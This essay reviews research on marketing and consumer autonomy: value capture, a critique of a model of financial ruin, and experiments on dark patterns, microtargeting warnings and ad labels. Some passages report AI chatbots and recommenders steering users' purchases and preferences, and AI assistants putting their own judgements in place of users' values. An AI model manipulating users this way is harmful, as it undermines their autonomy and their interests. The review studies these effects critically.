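Even strong persuasive effects can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions by 12.9 points at first, but by 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September. In another of their studies, an AI asked people to donate to charity, and about four and a half months later this had no detectable effect on whether they would donate again. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all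 the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But shoppers go to an assistant to ask what they should buy. A sale also doesn't require a lasting change of mind. If the man's enthusiasm for the jacket fades within a week, he has still spent the $140 unless he returns it.

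## Can marketing replace a person's values as well as sway a purchase?

The man who bought the waxed jacket on impulse may regret it a week later because he still cares more about seeing his sister. Suppose that after a year of similar clips he no longer has such regrets, because he has come to think a good weekend is one that looks good in photographs. He would now endorse each purchase, so judged individually they would look more autonomous than before, but many people would think something worse had happened to him.

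One way this could come about is through value capture. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, holds that it happens when three conditions are met:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. The person's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit expression of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number.
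3. That expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life.

### Step counts and law schools

A relative of Nguyen's had looked forward to touring Europe with two old friends and enjoying museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything that competed with it.

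His other main example comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the *US News & World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings, American law schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving the local community, and choosing between them made many applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants assumed they should get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Most schools also gave up their distinctive missions, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants.

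Nguyen treats the applicants as the clear case of capture. A dean who chases the rankings to keep donations may care about the old mission as much as ever and only be responding to an incentive. Some of the applicants may also be responding to an incentive without having changed their values, since employers look at rankings too.

Paying attention to a number is not capture either. Someone who feels stiff after long days at a laptop might aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether they feel better. If they would drop the target when the answer was no, the step count is a proxy they control.

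In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values in the old terms but use a metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. An academic might sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by how often others cite it, and gradually write more articles like her most cited ones. Asking her what she values would not reveal the change.

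### Why a ready-made value may not fit

Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to buying clothes off the rack, which saves effort but gives a worse fit. People find out which aims suit them partly by trying them, an idea he takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he looked instead for elegant climbs that he could do with control. Other climbers thrive on the scale, so the problem was that this aim did not suit him.

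He could change his own aim but not the scale, which is useful only because it means the same thing to everyone. Institutions need measures that strangers can apply and compare. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor land, and only people who knew the area could work out its size. Acres are much easier to administer, but they don't measure whether the land can support a family. Someone who adopts an institution's measure as a personal value accepts the same simplification, although they have no institution to run.

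People willingly adopt simple values because they are easy to understand, and people tend to trust what they understand easily. Simple values also make progress obvious, as points do in a game, and make choices easier to justify to others. For example, a shopper can defend buying a casserole dish more quickly by citing its 4.8-star rating than by describing their grandmother's kitchen.

Willingly adopting a value still counts as value capture, since agreeing to a value does not make it fit the person any better. Nguyen compares it to accepting a software licence, where the user consents but cannot change the terms. Likewise, a Fitbit owner has no say in how the device counts steps.

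Nguyen's main argument is therefore about how well people's lives go, and only indirectly about autonomy. He gave up an earlier version that treated value capture as a violation of autonomy, because it could not account for feminist work on how much even autonomous people owe to others. He is undecided about whether a better version is possible. So evidence that a shopper's values had been captured would not by itself prove a loss of consumer autonomy, which would also depend on whether the shopper could still question the metric.

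### Four ways to shop by numbers

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana extend the idea to marketing, arguing that personalised ads, urgency cues and manipulative design lead people to adopt consumption values without recognising how far these depart from their own long-term goals. Their account is narrower than Nguyen's definition, which also covers people who know exactly what they are adopting. It is also too broad in another way, because its main example is impulse buying, which can leave a person's values unchanged. The man who regrets his jacket, for example, is judging it by the values he had before he saw the clip.

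Regret doesn't always show that a shopper's own values are intact, because it matters what the shopper regrets. Someone who is annoyed at buying a coat for 40% off because it was 60% off a week later may be thoroughly captured. The ratings, discounts and scores shown with products online are better candidates for value capture than impulse buying is.

Mei reads novels to be surprised, and to save time she starts skipping any with fewer than 4.5 stars. If she sometimes asks whether the highly rated books surprised her, the rating is a proxy. It becomes application capture when she judges whether a book was good by its stars, so that if a 4.7-star novel bores her, she assumes the fault is hers.

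Thrift is the value that discounts put at risk. Dana needs two jumpers, which cost $50 each at full price. She finds them at 60% off and buys eight at $20 each. By the shop's reckoning she has saved $240, but she has spent $160, when the two she needed would have cost $100 at full price or $40 on sale. Dana would still say that she values thrift, but the way she decides whether she has been thrifty has changed.

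Loyalty tiers show how capture differs from an incentive. Suppose a hotel chain gives Gold status to customers who spend $2,000 in a year, and by December Omar has spent $1,850. Booking a $150 night he doesn't need makes sense if the perks are worth $200 to him, but he loses $90 if they are worth only $60. A single losing booking could be a miscalculation. His behavior looks more like capture if he knows what the perks are worth and still plans his holidays around the status, choosing the chain's airport hotel over a seaside guesthouse he would enjoy more.

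The desire for followers can replace another value altogether. Suppose the man with the jacket posts photographs from his walks, and gains 40 followers when he wears something new but only five when he doesn't. If posting is his job, buying new clothes may be a business expense. But if he buys them because he now walks to gain followers, and he turns down friends who would rather not be photographed, the desire for followers has replaced the desire for companionship that first drew him to the clip.

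These cases are invented and show only what capture by marketing would look like. Nguyen's argument requires only that institutions need to manage information on a large scale, not that they have bad motives. A shop, however, designs its discounts and tiers to sell things, so a customer who adopts them as values is adopting a standard that rises with spending. This makes a poor fit more likely than in Nguyen's examples.

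Star ratings are a partial exception because shoppers produce them. Nguyen uses a separate term, value swamping, for cases where people help set a shared standard that then crowds out their own. Such a standard usually fits people better than a purely external one, but it still leaves out whatever a large group can't easily compare. Reviewers also have little say in the rating scale, so star ratings fall somewhere between a shared standard and an external one.

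### White's case against the control argument

*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) uses Nguyen's ideas to replace a more familiar complaint about targeted ads and feeds, which White calls the control argument. In White's reconstruction, the argument has four premises: things around us can capture our attention automatically, we cannot prevent this, the persuasive design of apps and ads captures attention in this way, and losing control of our attention for long periods harms us.

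White's first objection is that the argument relies on an outdated division between attention that people direct and attention that conspicuous things grab. Psychologists have found that past experience, mood and motivation also affect what people notice, and these don't fit neatly into either category. The second objection is that targeted ads mostly don't work. White cites the writer Tim Hwang, who reports that 44% of viewers clicked on the first banner ads in 1994, compared with less than 1% today. White suggests that people have learned to ignore banner ads.

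In White's alternative, the harm comes from value collapse, which follows prolonged value capture. People's values direct their attention, and a very explicit value sharply limits what counts as worth attending to. The experiences that might reveal the value as too crude usually fall outside those limits, so the person has little reason to seek them out. Mei could open a 3.4-star novel whenever she liked, so nobody is controlling her. But because she never does, she doesn't find out what the star ratings leave out.

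According to White, marketing can replace a person's values in two ways. Platforms need to measure attention to sell it, so they count clicks and likes, and users may come to judge themselves by the same counts. Ads also tie products to things that money can't buy, such as friendship or esteem. Someone who wants to be cool may start to think of Nike shoes without ever clicking on an ad. The philosopher John Waide observed in 1987 that if enough people accept such a link, it becomes partly true. The shoes then bring some esteem because other people have learned to esteem those who wear them.

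### Does White's evidence support the argument?

White's criticism works against the claim that people cannot help what they attend to, but less well against the weaker claim that feeds make it harder for people to attend to what they had planned. In an experiment that White cites, Brian Anderson and colleagues (2011) taught people, without their realising it, to associate a colour with winning money. The colour later slowed them down when it appeared in a different task, where it was irrelevant. White takes this as evidence that what people value limits what they notice. But the participants were trying to find something else, so the colour also drew their attention against their own aims, which is a mild form of what the control argument describes.

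The experiment is also very different from shopping, and searching more slowly for a target is not a change in what a person cares about. White concedes that the experiment may conflate reward with value, and that laboratory conditions differ from those online.

The evidence about ads supports a narrower conclusion than White draws. Low click rates do not establish that ads have little effect on purchases. White also applies the argument to every kind of automated influence, including recommendations and the order of search results, where effects can be much larger. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them.

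The evidence that automated systems change values is weaker still. White cites Carroll and colleagues as showing that recommenders trained for long-term engagement often manipulate users' preferences, but the users in that study were simulated.

White also has to explain how ads too weak to sell a product could be strong enough to reshape anyone's values. The answer relies on scale. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for small or rare effects on individuals that add up across a population. If a campaign changes what one person in 200 admires, it affects 500,000 people in an audience of 100 million. That could matter a great deal to rival companies, but the other 99.5 million people would keep their values. Waide's point about esteem is more promising, because it explains how a change could spread from the people an ad persuades to people who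 want their approval. White offers no measurement of how often this happens.

### Can a person choose to be captured?

One objection to Nguyen is that people can choose a metric reflectively. A busy parent might decide to buy whichever toaster has the most stars and spend the afternoon with the children. Nguyen can accept much of this. The rating is still a proxy for quality if the parent would notice that the toasters kept breaking and start choosing them differently. If the parent never thinks about toasters again, the ratings may have captured one small part of life, but the time saved could easily be worth it.

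Nguyen recommends what he calls value federalism, using shared standards where coordination matters, as in cutting carbon emissions, and personal ones where fit matters more, as in music or family life. Problems arise when the most widely shared standards take over everywhere. He returned to the subject of metrics in his book *The Score* (2026).

A second objection, which Hayek made to Galbraith, is that people get nearly all their wants from others. Nguyen agrees, but he doesn't think this is a problem if people adapt the values they take on. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she valued in it. By this standard, a teenager who discovers clothes through an influencer and ends up sewing her own has not been captured. But adaptation comes in degrees, and Nguyen gives no rule for how much is enough.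 His account therefore works better for extreme cases than for ordinary ones, such as someone who likes a brand partly for its image and partly for its comfortable shoes.

### Is an unnoticed change of values wrong without manipulation?

A separate debate, which began with AI systems that help people make decisions, concerns values that change without the person noticing. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, which means acting on values that are truly one's own. They think AI advice can bias how people form values in one area of life while leaving their autonomy elsewhere intact. For instance, a shopping assistant might change what someone values in clothes but not in friends.

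In a 2025 commentary, Aboodi replied that inauthentic changes of value may be an issue when manipulation causes them, but are not an independent problem. Aboodi also argued that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is specific to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) answer that value changes people don't notice can alienate them from their own identity, and that designers should take this into account. They see a particular risk for people outside WEIRD cultures, because large language models tend to reflect American values.

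Much depends on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often impossible to identify when an algorithm selects content. If manipulation requires intention, Aboodi's view implies that there is nothing wrong with a recommender that learned by trial and error to make shoppers ashamed of their old coats, which is hard to accept. If manipulation includes any influence that exploits or bypasses judgement, the recommender is manipulative, and the two sides disagree much less.

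*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, looks at the effect on the user rather than at intention. It considers people disempowered to the extent that, among other things, their value judgements are not true to their values, and it warns that even a well-intentioned AI can cause this by substituting its own judgements for theirs.

Still, Aboodi is right that a change can go unnoticed and be harmless. Someone who moves to a new city may gradually start dressing like the neighbours, and nobody has wronged them. An unnoticed change in a shopper's values is therefore not enough to justify a complaint against the seller.

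Nguyen's argument about fit does not depend on which side of this debate is right. A hotel chain that publishes honest rules for its Gold status may manipulate nobody and do nothing wrong, and Omar may know what he is doing, but he is still worse off staying at the airport instead of by the sea. Aboodi's point about culture is also a weaker objection to this argument, because the argument concerns whether values suit the people who live by them, and Nguyen applies it to communities as well as individuals.

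### Evidence of lasting change

To find out whether marketing changes values, researchers would need to follow the same people over a long period, with some seeing less marketing than others. They would also need to study people's choices as well as their stated values, because marketing could change how people apply their values without changing what they say those values are.

The arguments for value capture by marketing don't rest on evidence of this kind. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana offer a mathematical model of spending. They also cite research in which consumers blamed marketing for excessive consumption, but people can be wrong about what influences them. White relies on laboratory studies, simulations and examples.

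Law school rankings may be the closest real case, since a law degree is a very expensive purchase and the rankings changed how people chose one. But Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions, and it is hard to tell from these which students had come to care about rank itself and which cared about getting a job. The rankings also came from a magazine, not from the schools selling the degrees.

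Two experiments described earlier followed people for about two months, though both were about politics. X's algorithmic feed shifted some views slightly but left party loyalty unchanged, and covert argument from a chatbot barely changed opinions. These results give some reason to doubt that commitments change quickly, but they can't rule out that many years of advertising affect what people want from life.

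Facebook's nine-year experiment with ad-free news feeds was close to the design needed to test whether ads change people's values. Researchers with the same access as Brynjolfsson and colleagues could ask users with and without ads how much possessions and status matter to them, and compare what they buy. Finding no difference would be inconclusive, because users without ads on Facebook would still have seen plenty of advertising elsewhere. A clear difference would be strong evidence that ads can change what people value.

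## Can pressure to spend ruin a consumer who plans perfectly?

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana model consumers' finances, but their model doesn't cover changes in consumers' values. Their paper appeared in August 2025 and has been accepted by the Journal of Social Computing. They assume perfect planning to rule out irrationality as the cause of harm, and they report that "even rational, utility-maximizing agents can experience early financial ruin" when they face unavoidable bills, algorithmic persuasion or unpredictable working hours. Their theorems support a much weaker claim, that a person whose essentials cost more than their income will eventually run out of savings, with or without persuasion.

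### Assets, income and ruin

The consumer starts with some assets and decides in each period, which could be a month, how much to consume:

next period's assets = return × (assets − consumption) + income

aₜ₊₁ = Rₜ(aₜ − cₜ) + yₜ

The main theorems set the return R to 1, so savings earn no interest. Someone with 1,000 who consumes 110 and earns 100 therefore starts the next period with 990. Consumption can't exceed assets, which rules out borrowing.

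Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of consumption, for example, consuming 100 gives 10 and consuming 400 gives only 20. Utility also counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor β of 0.9, a benefit counts for 90% of its size one period later and 81% two periods later. A perfect planner knows the odds of each possible future and chooses the plan with the highest expected total of βᵗu(cₜ).

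Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana define ruin as assets falling to zero or below after a finite number of periods. They describe this as running out "within a short period", but the formal definition has no time limit, so running out after 500 years would count.

### Theorem 1: a fixed amount for ever

The first theorem covers obligatory consumption, where the consumer picks an amount at the start and must then consume exactly that much in every period. Under the theorem, a rational consumer goes to ruin if average income is known and utility has the shape described above.

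The proof compares spending a fixed amount every period forever with spending everything in a single spree. The fixed amount can't exceed average income Y, so its total utility is at most u(Y)/(1 − β), and a rich enough consumer can get more from the spree. With square-root utility, a discount factor β of 0.9 and an income of 100, the fixed plan gives a total utility of 10/0.1 = 100. Since the square root of 10,000 is also 100, the spree gives more only if the consumer spends over 10,000. The proof therefore works here only for someone who starts with over 100 periods' income, a condition missing from the theorem.

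People with less money can reach the same result more gradually. Someone with 1,000 could consume 125 a period for 36 periods, after which they could not afford another 125. That plan is worth about 109 even if the later periods count for nothing, so it beats consuming 100 forever. This is because a person who must always consume the same amount and never run out can spend only their income. They can use the 1,000 only if they plan to run out.

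So "ruin" in this theorem is the plan the consumer likes best. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana extend the result to people who need a minimum amount for food and shelter, but by the same argument, their best plan soon leaves them unable to eat. In the theorem, the consumer sets the amount and there is no seller, whereas real obligatory payments do harm because someone else sets the amount and the payer can't reduce it when their income falls.

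### Theorem 2: essentials that cost more than income

The second theorem is meant to cover algorithmic persuasion. The consumer may now vary their spending as long as it covers essentials. Income stays within ε of its average, Y, and the cost of essentials stays within δ of its average, B. The theorem also assumes that B is greater than Y, and concludes that the consumer will very probably run out of assets in a finite time.

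The proof has two steps. Since the consumer buys at least the essentials, their assets can't be higher than if they had bought nothing else. That upper limit falls by B − Y per period on average, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that good luck is unlikely to hold it up for long. If a₀ is the starting assets, then from period 2a₀/(B − Y) onwards:

chance of still being solvent at period T ≤ exp[−(B − Y)²T / 8(δ + ε)²]

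Suppose a household starts with 1,000, earns an average of 100 a period and spends an average of 110 on essentials, with each staying within 10 of its average. Its expected assets fall by 10 a period and reach zero at period 100. At period 200 the exponent is −(10² × 200)/(8 × 20²) = −6.25, so the chance that the household is still solvent is at most about 0.2%.

This is correct if good and bad periods are independent of each other, but it isn't surprising, because no plan could save a household whose essentials keep costing more, on average, than it earns. The proof also discards impulse spending in its first step, so it applies even to someone who has never seen an advertisement. Persuasion would use up the savings faster. Another 15 of spending per period would raise the average shortfall to 25, and the savings would last 40 periods instead of 100. But the theorem doesn't measure this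 effect, or explain why a perfect planner who can't afford essentials would buy anything else.

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also take the theorem to mean that low and highly variable incomes make early ruin likely, but the formula doesn't show this for variability. If income and essentials could each vary by 20, the upper limit on the chance of being solvent at period 200 would rise from 0.2% to 21%. The theorem is therefore less informative about volatile incomes, but this doesn't mean volatility protects anyone.

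*Counting Hours, Counting Losses* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for people with unpredictable work, the benefit of knowing their income in advance in some cases grows in proportion to the length of notice.

### Can assets reach zero at all?

The definition of ruin conflicts with the ban on borrowing. If consumption can't exceed assets, a consumer can at worst spend everything before the next income arrives. If that income is 100, they then have 100. As long as income is always positive, nobody in the model can be ruined.

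*The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* (Ma, Stachurski and Toda, 2019) analyses the kind of savings model that Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana build on, and also notes that assets stay above zero when income does. In the work-scheduling paper, Nokhiz and colleagues describe the spending limit as what lets a worker consume without going to ruin. An appendix to the 2025 model proves that a planner with complete freedom avoids ruin, and notes that assets can reach zero only in a period without income.

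In the example for Theorem 2, the rules conflict at around period 90, when the household has about 100, needs 110 for essentials and can't borrow the difference. Defining ruin as being unable to pay for essentials would resolve the conflict, and the theorem's conclusion would still hold, with slightly earlier dates.

That definition would also cover people the current one excludes. With square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.9, a perfect planner with no income would spend 19% of their remaining assets each period. Assets of 1,000 would shrink to about 15 after 20 periods but never reach zero.

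### Theorem 4: a budget that already balances

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana recommend value deliberation, which means working out what one cares about and what that implies for particular decisions. They suggest that consumers learn how marketing works, budget for real needs first and treat recommendations as ideas to explore. They support this advice formally with Theorem 4.

The consumer in the theorem first pays fixed costs of b for essentials, obligatory payments and a set amount of impulse buying, and is free to spend the rest. If income is at least b in every period and the discount factor is above one half, the best plan avoids ruin.

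To prove this, they suppose that the best plan stops after some final purchase, and then find a better plan. For example, if b is 90, the discount factor is 0.9 and utility is the square root of consumption, a final purchase of 200 is worth about 14. Consuming 110 instead, and then 90 in every later period, is worth about 96. A similar comparison works when the final purchase is less than twice b, so a plan that stops is never the best.

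The proof of Theorem 4 works, but mainly because it assumes that income always covers the fixed costs. Theorem 2 assumes that income doesn't cover essentials on average, which is why the two consumers end up differently. Both can plan perfectly, and neither theorem has a variable for financial knowledge, budgeting skill or resistance to advertising. Theorem 4 therefore can't show that education works, which would have to be tested in trials with real people.

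Avoiding ruin is also a low standard. If the man with the waxed jacket bought another one whenever he had $140 to spare, and so never visited his sister, he would still satisfy Theorem 4. The model can't represent his loss because it counts all consumption alike. The paper describes persuaded shoppers as victims of value capture, but the consumer in its model has no separate values to lose.

### What the simulations add

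An appendix simulates 50,000 consumers over 100 months, using American figures for income and spending. In the general population, each consumer starts with $141,140. Many are ruined within ten months, while some last to the end. The appendix also compares income groups:

| Simulated group | Average monthly income | Average monthly spending | Monthly discount factor | Weight on a benefit a year away |
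|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | $5,957 | $5,253 | 0.95 | 54% |
| Low income | $1,899 | $2,850 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| High income | $8,870 | $7,083 | 0.9 | 28% |

At the averages for the general population, assets would grow by about $700 a month, so something other than ordinary bills must be emptying these accounts. The most likely cause is the discount factor, which makes consumers so impatient that they prefer to spend their savings almost at once. The low-income group has a shortfall of about $950 a month. If its members also start with $141,140, as the appendix implies, their savings would last 148 months, yet nearly all of them are ruined in the first month of the simulation.

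The discount factors are far lower than estimates from real households. In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2007) used Americans' wealth and credit card debt to estimate a factor of 0.96 a year, assuming ordinary discounting. A factor of 0.95 a month is equivalent to 0.54 a year.

They also report values of 0.5 and 0.9 for people with low and high incomes, and 0.50 and 0.83 for people with high school and college education, and the appendix uses the same numbers. But in the work of Laibson and colleagues, these numbers measure present bias, a single reduction that applies to everything after the present. A present-bias value of 0.5 roughly halves the weight of a benefit next year, while a monthly discount factor of 0.5 halves it every month and leaves almost nothing after a year.

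The simulations also don't include otherwise identical consumers who face no persuasion, so they can't show how much ruin persuasion causes. The simulated differences between income and education groups largely reflect the level of impatience the researchers assigned to each group.

### How persuasion could lead to ruin

In a simpler example, a household earns 100 a month, needs 90 for essentials and spends 15 on things that marketing has persuaded it to buy. Each month it spends all its pay and takes the other 5 from savings, so savings of 1,000 last 200 months. Without those purchases, its savings would have grown to 3,000 by then.

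Even with no savings left, the household isn't ruined, because it can cut the persuaded purchases from 15 to 10 and live on its income. But it has lost its protection against bad luck. Essentials for six months without work would cost 540, and after 92 months the household has just enough savings to cover that. If the job loss came any later, the savings would run out before the six months ended, even if the household stopped all other spending at once.

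A perfect planner would have allowed for that risk and bought the extra things only if they were worth it. To represent purchases that aren't worth it, the model would need two measures of value, one that drives the purchase and one that the person would endorse on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues did this by giving each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. But someone whose impulses override their considered priorities is no longer planning perfectly. Sellers could still ruin a perfect planner by raising the price of an essential such as medicine, but that would be a failure of agency involving no persuasion.

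Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana acknowledge that their model is deliberately simple. It leaves out present bias, inflation and recessions, and its theorems assume that everyone faces similar pressures, although platforms may target some groups more than others. They argue that the harms could be greater in a more realistic model. They also list the absence of debt as a limitation, since credit lets people buy what they otherwise couldn't but adds interest costs.

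Suppose the household in the example keeps spending 105 a month after its savings run out, borrowing the missing 5 at 2% a month. After 56 months it owes about 508, and the monthly interest is slightly more than the 10 it has left after essentials. From then on, the debt would keep growing even if the household gave up every persuaded purchase.

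## Do warnings, labels and awareness protect shoppers?

Experiments can test Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana's advice that consumers should learn how marketing works. In the jacket order, a pre-ticked box added a $12 bottle of waterproofing spray. To avoid paying for the spray, the man has to know that shops pre-tick boxes, notice this one and untick it. Even then, he could spend $140 on a jacket he didn't need. Knowing about a tactic, noticing it, resisting it and choosing better are separate steps, though awareness campaigns tend to treat them as one.

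### What shoppers know about persuasion

Researchers who studied persuasion once paid little attention to what the audience knows about the persuader. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people develop beliefs about what sellers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics work on the mind, and whether they are effective or fair. People use these beliefs to judge the product and the seller, and to decide how to respond. A shopper who hears a salesman praise the most expensive boots may suspect he earns a commission, give the praise less weight and ask which pair is lightest.

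In this model, persuasion knowledge helps people pursue their own goals, which may or may not mean resisting persuasion. Someone may recognise an ad for a restaurant, decide that a place willing to pay for publicity is probably good, and book a table.

Knowledge of advertising also doesn't protect shoppers if it doesn't come to mind. According to the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people's suspicion of a sales motive depends on how readily the idea occurs to them and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Someone who knows a great deal about advertising may therefore not use that knowledge while scrolling through videos after dinner.

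### Noticing a dark pattern without resisting it

Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people in Britain. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most knew that the design of websites and apps could influence their choices (average 1.05), but they were unsure whether manipulative design could harm them (0.00), and they worried about it more for other people (0.60) than for themselves (−0.29).

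The researchers then showed everyone ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each and asked them to look for anything that might influence their behaviour. Nine of the screens contained dark patterns, and 59% of people identified at least five. After explaining each design, the researchers asked people how likely it was to influence them, again on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Screen | Identified correctly | Average rating of likely influence |
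|---|---|---|
| Hotel page warning that few rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal button that shames the user | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode that plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| Account-closing page that hides information | 16% | 0.36 |
| Single button that accepts several terms at once | 14% | 0.36 |

Nearly everyone noticed the hotel's warning, but on average they still expected it to influence them. Most also noticed the shaming button, which made them say they liked wearing "lame clothes", and expected to ignore it. A companion paper, *All in one stroke?* (2021), argues that people need help protecting themselves from designs they recognise but find hard to resist.

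People who spotted more dark patterns expected to resist them slightly better. For each additional pattern they identified, their total influence rating was 0.58 points lower on a scale from −18 to 18. General awareness of manipulation made no difference on average.

These ratings are people's predictions about themselves, and they may be inaccurate. In the data-protection experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, a mild dark pattern more than doubled sign-ups, although people who saw it felt almost as free to refuse as those who didn't. The survey probably also overstates how much people notice when they are shopping, because it told them what to look for. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues describe an earlier study of mobile apps in which most participants missed the dark patterns but did better once they knew there might be some.

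### Training people to recognise targeted ads

A targeted ad is harder to notice than a stock warning because it can look like any other ad. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training would help people spot targeted ads. British women aged 18 to 40 saw ten ads for beauty products, five designed for extraverts and five for introverts, and had to say whether each ad targeted their own personality. Guessing would be right about half the time.

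In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group began by answering eight questions about extraversion and learning how they compared with other people. That group classified 90% of the ads correctly. The other group, which answered questions about technology instead, classified 64% correctly.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested parts of the training separately. Reading a description of extraversion made almost no difference: accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% after an unrelated description. Answering the questions about extraversion without feedback raised accuracy to 83%, compared with 67% after the unrelated questions. To improve, people therefore had to think about how extraverted they were, as well as know that advertisers were targeting that trait. The training did more than make the women suspicious of every ad, because calling every ad targeted would have been correct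 only 50% of the time.

The 90% figure probably overstates how well the training works, though. The researchers used the questionnaire to decide which ads matched each woman, then told her the result. A woman just on the extraverted side of average might not have thought of herself as an extravert until then. Moderate extraverts did poorly without this feedback and much better with it. In the second experiment, just answering the questions did not help them.

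A real shopper also wouldn't know which trait to think about, and a feed can target people by the hour or by what they watched last week. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether recognising the ads made them less persuasive, or whether anyone bought anything.

### Warnings on political ads

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a warning helps people resist targeted ads, though with political ads. They used software to judge whether the text of real British Facebook ads would appeal to people high or low in openness to new experiences. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, each person rated how persuasive they found five ads that did not match their personality and ten that did. Before five of the matching ads, a pop-up warned that the ad seemed to be written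 to appeal to them, and they had to close it to continue.

Without the warning, matching ads scored between 0.15 and 0.22 points higher than non-matching ads on a five-point scale. The warning lowered the matching ads' scores by 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the third study's drop was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning made no practical difference.

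That conclusion is a little too strong, because the researchers treated any change smaller than about 0.13 points as negligible. A 0.13-point drop in scores would have removed more than half of the advantage of targeting in every study. They estimated that the pop-up warning removed 12%, 22% and 37% of it. Most of the advantage remained, but the studies don't rule out a modest benefit from the warning.

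The warning may have been weak because the targeting seemed harmless. Participants knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had filled in themselves. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which ads became less effective when people learned that the targeting relied on information from outside the platform or on guesses about them. The jacket buyer might react more strongly if he learned that the platform had detected his lonely evenings than if a notice merely called the clip targeted. The pop-up may also have backfired with some people by seeming to confirm that the ad suited them.

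Targeting may not be the most persuasive part of a message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that political messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but that tailoring them to the reader gave no detectable advantage. A warning about targeting would not address most of what made those messages persuasive. People may respond differently to product ads, especially if they have no settled opinion.

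### What labels do to sales

*Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) reports the largest experiment on labels, which recorded the behavior of 265,975 users of the restaurant-search app Zomato over about six weeks in 2014. Some users saw no ads. Others saw ads that looked like ordinary listings, with either no label, a typical "Ad" or "Sponsored" label, or the same label with a bright yellow highlight.

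Ads raised the number of calls to the advertised restaurants by 67%. Highlighted labels produced about as many calls as typical ones, so making the labels more obvious did not deter people. Ads with labels also led to more calls than ads without them. Brandknew's *Native advertising can increase business appeal*, a repost of a Stanford summary, puts the increase at 77%. Almost all the extra calls from advertising came from people who saw an ad, kept searching, and later reached the restaurant through its ordinary listing.

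Sahni and Nair conclude that users recognised the ads and treated them as useful information. If so, the labels triggered persuasion knowledge, which helped the seller. The experiment doesn't show whether the callers enjoyed their meals more. Its participants were also already looking for a restaurant, whereas the man with the jacket had not been looking for a coat.

In the British headphone trial, labels made people less likely to choose sponsored products. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels made no significant difference. None of these experiments showed that labels led people to better products.

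Labels can also fail because people misread them. Sahni and Nair describe a survey of 598 internet users in which 27% thought a reporter or editor had written an article labelled "sponsored content".

A more basic problem with influencer posts is that they often have no label. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. They trained software on the wording of openly sponsored posts, then used it to look for similar wording in unlabelled posts. They estimate that 96% of sponsored posts did not disclose the sponsorship. The estimate assumes influencers write in much the same way whether or not they disclose, but a deliberately cautious version of the method still gives 82%.

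The researchers also showed Twitter users some sponsored posts with the labels removed, and 34% of the users could not identify the posts as sponsored. Labels would presumably have helped many of them. *Sponsored!* (2026), a review of 46 experiments, found that labels on influencer posts generally help people recognise advertising if the labels are prominent and clearly worded. The effects on persuasion were mixed, and some studies found that labels made posts more persuasive.

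### Changing the display instead of the shopper

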